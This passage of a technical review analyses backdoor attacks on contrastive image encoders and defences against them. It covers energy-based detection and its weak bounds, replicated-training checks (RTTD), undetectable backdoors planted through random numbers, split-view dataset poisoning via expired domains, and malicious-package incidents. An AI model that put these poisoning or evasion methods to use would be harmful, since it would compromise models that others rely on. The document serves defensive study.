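Chen and colleagues support the Platonic defence with a mathematical guarantee. Let Z_s be the suspect encoder's feature vector and Z_r the references' vectors. The ideal energy E\* is, up to a term that depends only on the references, the negative logarithm of the probability of Z_s given Z_r. Their first proposition states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] = I(Z_s; Z_r) + \mathbb{E}_{Z_r}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(Z_s)\,\Vert\,P(Z_s\mid Z_r)\big)\right] \ge I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

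The mutual information I measures how much the references reveal about the suspect encoder's vector. The other term can't be negative, so the more the encoders normally agree, the larger the average gap between matched and mismatched vectors must be.

The proof defines "mismatched" in a particular way. It draws the suspect vector at random, independently of the image that the references receive. An attacker doesn't choose at random, and an invented example shows why this matters. Suppose dogs, wolves, trucks and aeroplanes are equally common, and the references always identify them correctly. The suspect encoder sometimes gives a dog a wolf's vector, and it makes the corresponding mistakes with the other three classes. For an image of a dog, the energies are:

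| Vector from the suspect encoder | Probability on clean images | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Wolf | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Aeroplane | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average energy is 0.70 for matched vectors and 2.71 for random mismatches. Chen and colleagues propose setting the alarm level halfway between the two, which here is 1.70. A trigger that turns dogs into trucks has an energy of 4.61 and sets off the alarm, but one that turns dogs into wolves has an energy of only 1.27 and passes. The proposition is true in both cases because it concerns the average over random mismatches, and the attacker who chose wolves picked a mismatch below that average.

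Their second proposition is meant to turn the average gap into a limit on errors for individual images. If γ is the gap and κ measures how widely the energies vary, the chance of missing a mismatch is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

Chen and colleagues note that this condition holds automatically when the energy stays between two limits a and b, with κ equal to (b − a)/2. But the gap can't be larger than b − a, so the bound can't fall below exp(−½), or about 0.61. Even at best, then, the detector could miss 61% of mismatches without violating the guarantee, and the corresponding lower bound on the AUROC is negative. The guarantee is useful only if someone establishes a smaller κ, and even then it applies only to random mismatches.

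Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who compromises the references, but neither the propositions nor the experiments cover one who trains the suspect encoder to keep the energy of triggered images low. Their tests on adversarial perturbations give some idea of how hard such an attack might be to detect. The average AUROC against these perturbations was 0.76, and the worst was 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

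The attacker's task may still be hard, because a trigger that works on every image must also make the encoder represent trucks as wolves, and such changes would have high energy in the example above. The defence is therefore likely to work best against broad attacks with an unrelated target class, and worst against an attacker who only needs one class mistaken for a similar one.

### Repairing the encoder or its output

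A user who suspects a backdoor but can't replace the encoder can try to remove the backdoor. Han and colleagues' method, MIMIC, distils the suspect encoder into a new one that starts from random weights. MIMIC uses mutual information to find the layers of the old encoder that hold useful features and copies mainly from those. They report that it needs less than 5% of the clean data, though a user without the original dataset would have to find suitable images elsewhere. Distillation from a small set of images usually reduces accuracy somewhat, as it did when Saha and colleagues tried it on ImageNet-100.

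The test-time defences can also correct a single image or feature vector without changing the encoder. DEFUSE can partly redraw an image before the encoder processes it. Chen and colleagues used this method to lower the success rate of Carlini and Terzis's attack from 95.2% to 8.0%, but the classifier then labelled only 22.0% of the triggered images correctly. It gave most of the rest a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

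The Platonic defence works better with a second network, which uses the references to predict the vector the suspect encoder should have produced. Across the seven attacks on the image-only encoder, Chen and colleagues reduced the average success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Clean accuracy was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence. This correction takes more computation than detection. With a 10-step solver, each image needed 36 passes through the network. Cutting the solver to two steps lowered accuracy on images with the Noisy Alignment trigger to 11.2%.

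## Checking the training run

Besides running a detector on the finished encoder, a user could ask for evidence that the stated code, run on the stated data, produced its weights. Repeating the training will almost never produce identical weights, even if everyone is honest, because training uses random crops and a random batch order, and graphics processors add small numerical differences. Anyone who compares the two sets of weights therefore needs a way to tell ordinary differences from tampering.

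### Repeating parts of the run on other servers

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) propose RTTD, a method for a client who rents computing power and doesn't trust the supplier. (This is a different Jia from the one behind BadEncoder.) The method requires several cloud providers, n in total. The client gives one of them, the primary server, the whole job, including the data, training procedure, settings and starting weights. The primary server trains in stretches of k steps, called sub-runs, and returns the weights after each one. For m of these sub-runs, the client also sends the weights from the start of that sub-run to the other n − 1 servers, which train for the same k steps.

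Suppose 16 servers carry out the same sub-run, and the client assumes at least eight are honest. The 16 returned models form 120 pairs, and the client measures the distance between the models in each pair. Honest servers did the same work from the same starting point, so the distances between their models, which form at least 28 of the pairs, should be small and similar. Distances in pairs that include a tampered model should vary more, since each attacker is teaching its model a different hidden task.

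The client sorts the 120 distances and takes the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance as the honest range. If the primary server is honest, at least 7 of its 15 distances should fit this range. The client checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which assesses whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution. It rejects the primary server if the p-value is below 0.01.

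Comparing two networks' weights directly takes little compute, but a malicious server can plant its backdoor with a very low learning rate so that the weights barely move. RTTD normally uses Zest, a distance measure that compares the networks' behaviour. Zest hides different parts of some reference images, records each network's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions for each image. The coefficients of these linear models form the network's signature, and the distance between two networks is the cosine distance between their signatures.

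### Detection results and cost

In the main experiments, eight of the 16 servers were malicious, and each used a different backdoor attack. Over 15 runs with varied settings, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. It identified all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one honest server. The abstract reports 99.6% as the share of malicious servers identified, which was actually 100%.

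Accuracy fell to 74.0% when the sub-run came at the very start of training, where random differences have large effects. A learning rate ten times higher also spread the honest models too far apart for RTTD to find their range reliably. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues consider these minor limitations, because later training tends to erase a backdoor planted that early.

They also tested attackers who knew about Zest and trained their backdoored models to copy a clean model's predictions on partly hidden images. This training reduced the distances but never brought them into the range for honestly trained models, even when the attackers had the exact reference images.

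Repeating m sub-runs costs m·k·(n − 1) extra training steps. If training takes T steps in total and an attacker needs to tamper with only one, the chance that the client checks the right sub-run is

$$p = \frac{m\,k}{T}$$

Checking therefore adds p(n − 1) times the computation of the original run. With eight servers, a 50% chance of catching such an attacker would take as much extra computation as 3.5 further training runs.

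Checking takes much less computation if the attacker has to tamper repeatedly. The CIFAR-10 training run had 45 sub-runs. If the attacker tampered with ten of them and the client checked five at random, the client would have a 73% chance of checking at least one tampered sub-run. With eight servers, these checks would add about 78% to the computation needed for training.

The case that needs less computation may not apply to encoders. BadEncoder starts from a finished encoder, so a server could train honestly and plant the backdoor at the end. RTTD makes this harder because the server doesn't know how many sub-runs the client has planned. The client could also always check the last sub-run.

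### How many servers must be honest

RTTD needed about six honest servers to exceed 95% accuracy, whether there were 8 or 22 servers in total. Honest servers can be a minority because the method assumes that the malicious ones don't collude and that each plants a different backdoor. Their models then differ from one another as well as from the honest models.

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a test with three providers, one of them malicious. The client sent the same job to each provider five times, and the malicious provider returned five identical backdoored models. RTTD still identified the malicious provider, because the ten honest models outnumbered the five tampered ones. If colluding servers equal or outnumber the honest ones, the client could mistake their shared backdoor for normal behaviour.

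RTTD also can't detect a backdoor in the client's own data or code. Every honest server would train on the same poisoned images or run the same malicious augmentation routine, so their models would agree. The method therefore works against a dishonest operator, but not against someone who contributes poisoned data or malicious code.

### Whether replication would work for contrastive training

No one has tested RTTD on contrastive training. The published experiments use supervised image classifiers and, in one small test with five servers, a news article classifier. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues leave self-supervised learning to future work.

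Zest works only with classifiers, so checking an encoder would require a different distance measure. Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), which compares the internal activations of two networks, is a plausible choice because a client could apply it to feature vectors. CKA separated honest from tampered classifiers in the published tests, but Jia, Wyllie and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker trying to fool it.

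BadEncoder may be difficult to detect with any such measure, because one of its loss terms keeps the features of clean images close to their original values. If the client compares encoders only on clean images, the tampered one might look honestly trained. Contrastive training also depends heavily on random augmentation, which could make honestly trained encoders differ from one another more than honestly trained classifiers do.

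### Checking the loss calculation

A client who wants to catch malicious code has to examine the code or what it does. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* proposes a check on the computational graph, the record of the operations that produce the loss from a batch of images. Training software builds this graph to calculate gradients. The blind loss attack also passes triggered copies of the images through the model, which adds a branch to the graph.

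The defence has an expert inspect the graph of the untampered program, then save and sign it. During training, the software compares the graph behind each loss value with the signed one and requires an exact match. It must do this at every step, because attacking only a small share of the batches can plant a backdoor. Counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough, since malicious code can calculate a second loss without calling the usual function.

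Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype and used it to show how a backdoored graph differs from a normal one, but they don't report how often the check catches attacks or raises false alarms. They assume the attacker can change only the loss calculation, not the trusted graph.

This assumption excludes many of the attacks that matter for contrastive training. An augmentation routine that pairs a triggered image with a picture of the target class changes the images but not the operations performed on them afterwards, so the graph would be the same as in training without an attack. A malicious sampler that changes the batch order wouldn't alter the graph either.

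Ordinary software tests could also catch altered loss code, but the tests that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in three popular libraries checked only the loss's shape, which is how many numbers the calculation returns and how they are arranged. A loss of 0.34 and a loss of 5 would both pass, because each is a single number. The libraries may have added stricter tests in the several years since.

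A better test would run the loss function on a small, fixed input for which the correct loss is known. For instance, the earlier SimCLR example with two images should give a loss of about 0.34 at a temperature of 0.5. A small tolerance would allow for differences between graphics processors. This test would catch code that always adds a second loss, but it could miss code that adds one only once the model is nearly trained, as the blind attack can.

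### What a signature proves

Signatures protect files after someone has made them. The publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If even one weight changes, the check fails. The same method works for software packages and for provenance records, which list the code, data and machines that produced a file.

| Signed item | What a valid signature shows | What remains unknown |
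|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | The holder of the key signed this exact file | Whether the encoder already had a backdoor |
| Software package | The holder of the key signed this exact code | Whether someone added malicious code before the release |
| Provenance record | The holder of the key stated how the file was made | Whether the statement is true and the listed code is safe |

Signed weights are most useful against a republisher who passes off an altered encoder as the original. The user must obtain the real publisher's public key and use it to check the signature. A republisher can still sign the altered copy under their own name, and that signature will be valid.

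If the operator of a training run writes its provenance record, a dishonest operator can list clean code and data that they never used. A record produced by a separate system that the operator can't alter is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the libraries it lists are malicious. If someone later discovers that a particular version of a library was malicious, though, laboratories can use their records to find the encoders they trained with it.

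Signing the weights also doesn't protect the files around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) note that developers routinely verify weights and program files but protect wrapper scripts and configuration files much less. In tests on fifteen language and vision-language systems, the researchers changed the final output by altering these files without changing the weights. An encoder has similar files, such as the script that resizes its input images, so a publisher would need to sign those too.

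Cryptographic methods can prove that a server ran a stated program on stated data. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues think these methods currently require too much computation for deep learning. Even if the methods became practical, an operator could still plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study a client who pays an untrusted provider to train a classifier that answers +1 or −1. They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The Backdoor algorithm produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. The Activate algorithm uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

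$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in polynomial time can distinguish the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only submit inputs and read the answers, and the much stronger white-box undetectability extends this to tests with access to all the weights. A separate property, non-replicability, means that seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

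One construction adds a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. The provider attaches a small circuit that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. Nobody can forge a valid signature without the secret key, so no feasible number of test inputs will reveal the backdoor. This holds as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing inputs that trigger it doesn't help anyone make new ones. However, someone who inspects the network may find the circuit.

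Fine-tuning may not remove this kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. A small change to one weight can't change the vote, so every gradient is zero. But a developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that its weights didn't change.

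### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box construction is more relevant to checking a training run. It concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Here m is the number of features. The training program draws each vector g_i from a normal distribution and each shift b_i uniformly between 0 and 1, and then leaves them fixed. It learns only the output weights w_i from the data.

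The dishonest provider follows this procedure exactly, but draws the random vectors from a slightly different distribution. For a secret key s, the inner product of s with every g_i is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+s\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

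For example, suppose ⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i is 0.1, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, the total becomes 3.6 and the cosine is −0.81. When every term in the sum changes sign, so does the answer, whatever output weights the program learned. The provider doesn't need to tamper with the data, the code or how those weights are learned.

The altered vectors look like ordinary random ones. To tell them apart, a tester would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The altered vectors remain this hard to detect even if the provider hands over the weights, the training data and the random numbers. However, anyone who has both a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the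 key.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

| Construction | Models covered | Access at which it stays hidden | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier Features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Full model and training data | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
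| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Full model and training data | Detecting a hidden sparse pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

Neither white-box construction applies to a contrastive encoder. Both leave the hidden layer at its random starting values, whereas contrastive training adjusts every layer over many epochs. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive further gradient descent. The signature construction might be easier to adapt, since its added circuit could output a feature vector the attacker chooses. However, it would hide the backdoor only from users who don't look inside the network.

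### Why a replay must control the seed

Rerunning the training with the operator's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor exactly. The client would see matching weights, correct code and clean data, and might take this as proof that the operator trained the model honestly. Inspecting the random numbers wouldn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones.

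Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. In practice, the client could choose a seed, the short number from which a program generates all its random values, but would also need to trust the generator. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, notes that researchers showed that Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator, had a backdoor.

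RTTD controls only some of the randomness in training. The client can choose the starting weights, but each server in the experiments used its own seed afterwards, so a malicious server could try a batch-order attack. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues expect such an attack to produce unusual updates, but didn't test one. Giving every server the same seed would make honest models more alike and give a malicious server less freedom to choose its own batch order.

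According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), an attacker can also use randomness and weights to hide a trigger rule in ways that poisoned labels don't allow. If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggered inputs. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't teach it to the victim's model either. Goldwasser's provider avoids this limit by putting the secret into the model through the random numbers or the weights.

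Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. A defender may also struggle to collect enough triggered examples. The result covers only attacks that encode the secret in the labels. Poisoned captions are similar, but image-only contrastive poisoning has no labels and works through the images, so the proof doesn't apply.

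## Which kinds of access attackers have had

Papers on backdoors usually assume the attacker has some kind of access and measure what the attacker can do with it. They less often examine how an attacker would get that access. Carlini (2023) noted in the slides for a talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, that there were almost no "real" attacks despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning. The evidence on access comes mainly from a study of web datasets and a few attacks on software packages.

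### Buying part of a web-scale dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an outsider could get chosen images into a large dataset. Maintainers usually publish such datasets as a list of web addresses and captions, because distributing the images themselves raises cost, privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years later. If a site's domain has expired by then, a stranger can buy it and serve a different picture from the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different images.

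At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The paper is inconsistent about how much $1,000 would buy. Its text gives a minimum of 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, while its table gives minimums from 0.01% to 0.61%, including 0.05% for LAION-400M. Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, expired domains costing less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

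Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still download these datasets by buying six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logging the requests. They served no images, so they poisoned nothing, but they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

A domain buyer can change the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore searched LAION-400M for captions that already suited the attack and whose images were on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images in their own copy of the dataset, about 0.00025% of it, and trained a CLIP-style model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as the target class 60% of the time. In a second experiment, the attack made a safety filter label a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

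Each of these attacks affected one particular image and had no trigger, so none was a backdoor. But the same access would probably also let an attacker plant one. For Carlini and Terzis's attack, someone who owned the right domains could supply the patched photographs and find suitable captions already in place. However, the attack may need more than 300 pairs in a dataset over a hundred times larger than theirs.

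Image-only attacks look harder to carry out this way. Noisy Alignment succeeded more than half the time with 0.2% of ImageNet-100 poisoned. According to the table, $1,000 would buy a quarter of that share of LAION-400M, or 0.05%. But that is still about 200,000 images, which might be enough if the number of poisoned images matters more than their share.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

The study's other method, frontrunning, is for datasets made from periodic snapshots. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. English Wikipedia starts its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady rate. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article.

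They combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors had reverted past edits, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates. The method is a bigger threat to language models, which train on the article text, than to image encoders.

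### What the maintainers fixed

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) for every image. The user's software then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. By 2024, six datasets had added hashes, including LAION-400M and the two Conceptual Captions datasets. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

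Checking images against their original hashes rejects harmless changes as well as malicious ones. Of the 3.3 million images in the first Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Users have a strong reason to leave the check off, because enforcing it would lose them about two-thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes such as resizing, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the original's perceptual hash.

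Hashes also don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the maintainer first collected them, because the recorded hashes will match the poisoned versions. At least three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no image hashes.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or delay each snapshot's release while trusted moderators correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but their paper doesn't report that Wikipedia changed its procedure.

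Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains that hosted at least one changed image. The study therefore shows that outsiders could get this access cheaply, but provides no evidence that an attacker had used it.

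### Malicious packages: PyTorch and Ultralytics

For code, there is direct evidence of access, because attackers have repeatedly got malicious code into packages that machine-learning developers install.

In December 2022, someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. The PyTorch project, which develops a widely used deep-learning library, already distributed a package with that name from its own server as part of its "nightly" test versions. The standard installer gave PyPI precedence, so it fetched the uploaded package instead. This affected people who used that installer to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable version.

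According to the maintainers, the malicious program collected the machine's name, the username and the environment variables, which often contain passwords. It also read SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent everything to an outside server. It ran only if the user's code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The maintainers renamed the component and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

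The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLO models for detecting objects in images, came closer to computer vision. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) says that the attacker first compromised the automated workflows that build the company's Python package and then the token used to publish it. Four versions contained malicious code. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first stayed available for about 12 hours and the second for about one hour. The attacker published the other two directly to PyPI a few days later.

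The company's founder, Glenn Jocher, confirmed the first two compromised versions in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*, and said their purpose was cryptocurrency mining. The advisory *PYSEC-2024-154* (OSV, 2024) adds that the mining software ran when a user created a YOLO model. It also states that the malicious code was in the published package but not in the public source repository, so a developer who reviewed the source on GitHub would not have found it.

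The attacker's code ran when the user created a vision model, in the same process as the model. A backdoor attacker would want similar access, but this attacker used theirs to mine cryptocurrency.

### The two LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many language-model services through one interface. It was compromised on 24 March 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the written version of a public meeting held by the company's chief executive and technology chief. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a paper on malicious extensions to training software, dates the compromise to 2024, which appears to be a mistake.

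Sources also differ on how long the two malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reported that they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives the same starting time but puts PyPI's quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00, which is after both reported end times, to check for the affected versions.

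The March code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM believed the attacker had stolen publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner in its release process. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that researchers later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in this attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

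The second attack came on 21 October 2026, after LiteLLM had tightened its release process. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. LiteLLM later said that early accounts of how the attacker got in were partly wrong. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the company's completed investigation traced the attack to a key it had accidentally published in May and not revoked. The attacker used the key to obtain an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's repositories, and later two engineers' tokens. The attacker then used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

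According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the official source code for this version was clean because the altered pipeline took its code from a repository with a nearly identical name. The malicious package stole credentials and loaded tools for running further code remotely. It also installed files that ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

| Package | Date | How the attacker got in | What the code did |
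|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, used by PyTorch nightly | 25–30 December 2022 | Uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI | Stole files and credentials |
| Ultralytics | 4–7 December 2024 | Compromised the build workflows, then the publishing token | Mined cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 2026 | Probably used stolen publishing credentials | Stole credentials |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October 2026 | Used a leaked key, then stolen tokens | Stole credentials and loaded remote-control tools |

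### From stolen credentials to a backdoor

None of the maintainers describe code that changed a loss function, an augmentation routine or a model's weights. Stealing credentials or mining cryptocurrency isn't evidence of a planted backdoor. The attacks show that outsiders can get code onto developers' machines, but not that those outsiders could write code that plants a working backdoor in an encoder they have never seen.

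The October attack leaves slightly more room for doubt, because its remote-control tools could have run commands that don't appear in the package. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. The Vanguard USA reports that the security firm Wiz linked this to a scheme in which criminals run AI services at their victims' expense. An attacker can use or sell credentials immediately, but a backdoor is useful only if someone deploys the model and the attacker can later give it an input containing the trigger.

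The known cases may also be a biased sample. Victims can notice mining software because it uses a lot of computing power, and credential stealers because they have to send data somewhere. Code that only added a term to a loss function would need to do neither, so its absence from the known incidents doesn't mean that nobody has tried it.

Even if PyPI deleted a malicious package quickly, a long pre-training run that had already started with it would keep using it unless someone stopped the run. However, few runs are likely to start within a window of two or three hours.

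Attackers can also use stolen credentials to gain a different kind of access. Someone who steals a laboratory's cloud login may be able to edit its training run, and someone who steals its publishing token may be able to replace the weights it distributes. In October, the attacker started with a leaked key and gained control of a release process, with nearly an insider's powers. A threat model that treats the code contributor and the operator as separate people could fail to cover such an attack.

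### Dangerous files and dangerous weights on model hubs

An attacker can alter an encoder and republish it on a model hub, a site where people share trained models. The files can contain malicious code that runs when a user loads the model, or the weights can contain a backdoor.

Malicious files are a conventional security problem. A file in pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can run code when a program opens it. Other models come with their own Python code, which the user has to run to load the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* surveyed the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, and found that nearly half required users to run such code. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Siddiq and colleagues, which counted more than 45,000 repositories across five platforms with model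 code that runs automatically, and found that none of the platforms isolated the code from the rest of the user's machine.

These figures measure exposure, not attacks, since most custom model code is presumably harmless. They also mainly concern language models, and an encoder with a standard architecture may need no custom code.

A BadEncoder-style backdoor doesn't need any executable code. The altered encoder has the same architecture and file type as the original, and only its weights differ. Formats that store only numbers, such as Safetensors, prevent a weights file from running code when it is opened, but would preserve the backdoor exactly. A malware scanner would find nothing in such a file. Reports of "malicious models" on a hub are therefore weak evidence about backdoored weights unless they distinguish backdoored weights from malicious code.

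It is unknown whether anyone is using a backdoored contrastive encoder outside a laboratory. The package attacks don't help settle this, because none of them involved an encoder's weights, and the BadEncoder experiments show only that the modification works. A shortage of public reports would be only weak evidence against such use, since users have little reason to test an encoder that seems to perform normally.

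### The dispute over which attacker is realistic

The main advantage of data poisoning for an attacker is that it requires the least access. Carlini and colleagues assume a relatively unskilled attacker with little money and no inside knowledge, who only has to change what a few web addresses return. The attacker doesn't have to deceive a code reviewer, steal a password or persuade anyone to download an unofficial file.

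Rahaman and colleagues object that this access is too limited to be useful. They say that real attackers control well under 0.1% of open data sources, while conventional backdoor attacks need 5% to 10% of the training data. The first figure is roughly right for an attacker with a $1,000 budget targeting the largest datasets, but too low for some smaller datasets. The second is too high for contrastive training, where BLTO worked with 1% of the images poisoned and Carlini and Terzis's attack worked with 0.01% of the captioned pairs poisoned. The objection is therefore reasonable for image-only attacks on very large datasets, but weak for attacks on systems such as CLIP.

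Their own attack uses access to both the training data and the training software. The attacker adds poisoned images with a hidden mark to the data and gets the victim to install a malicious extension to the software. When the extension detects the mark, it strengthens the image's effect on the model and repeats it in later batches. With a single poisoned image, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Neither part of the attack needs to have much effect by itself, but the attacker must compromise both the data and the software in the same training run.

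Rahaman and colleagues cite the LiteLLM compromise as evidence that the threat they describe is realistic. The compromise supports only their claim about delivery. It put malicious code in a package that developers trusted, but that code stole credentials and, as far as the maintainers report, never affected a training calculation. They argue more convincingly that signing a package authenticates it without revealing what it does during training, as the October release later demonstrated.

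A second objection to data poisoning is that the attacker has to guess what people will build on the encoder. A BadEncoder attacker has to guess too, but can test the backdoor on a likely task before republishing the encoder. Data poisoners have less to guess when the training data has captions, because an attacker who links a trigger to the words "stop sign" can affect any zero-shot classifier that has stop signs as a class.

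Weight modification works only if the victim chooses the altered copy. *Secret Stealing Attacks* argues that this can easily happen, because practitioners increasingly download open models and run the code that comes with them, and the attacker needs only one organisation to pick the wrong model. This is plausible for language models, where people publish thousands of adapted versions. It is less clear for encoders such as CLIP, because a user who wants the original can get it from OpenAI. Someone republishing CLIP would probably do better by offering something the original lacks, such as a version adapted to medical images.

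Code-only attackers see less than an operator but may reach every user of a library. Help Net Security puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, and The Vanguard USA reports about 49,000 downloads of the malicious October version in less than two hours. Carlini and colleagues counted just over 800 vulnerable dataset downloads in their whole study. This comparison overstates the code attacker's advantage, because many package downloads probably come from automated systems that install the same software repeatedly, and LiteLLM isn't used for pre-training encoders. An attacker who wants a backdoor in a particular laboratory's encoder needs that laboratory to install the malicious version before a training run, so downloads by anyone else are of little use.

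None of these incidents involved a dishonest laboratory or contractor, which recent papers on contrastive backdoors often assume as the attacker. The October attack on LiteLLM suggests that an outsider could sometimes get similar control with stolen credentials. That attacker had the owner's token for eleven days before publishing anything, which would be long enough to tamper with many training runs.
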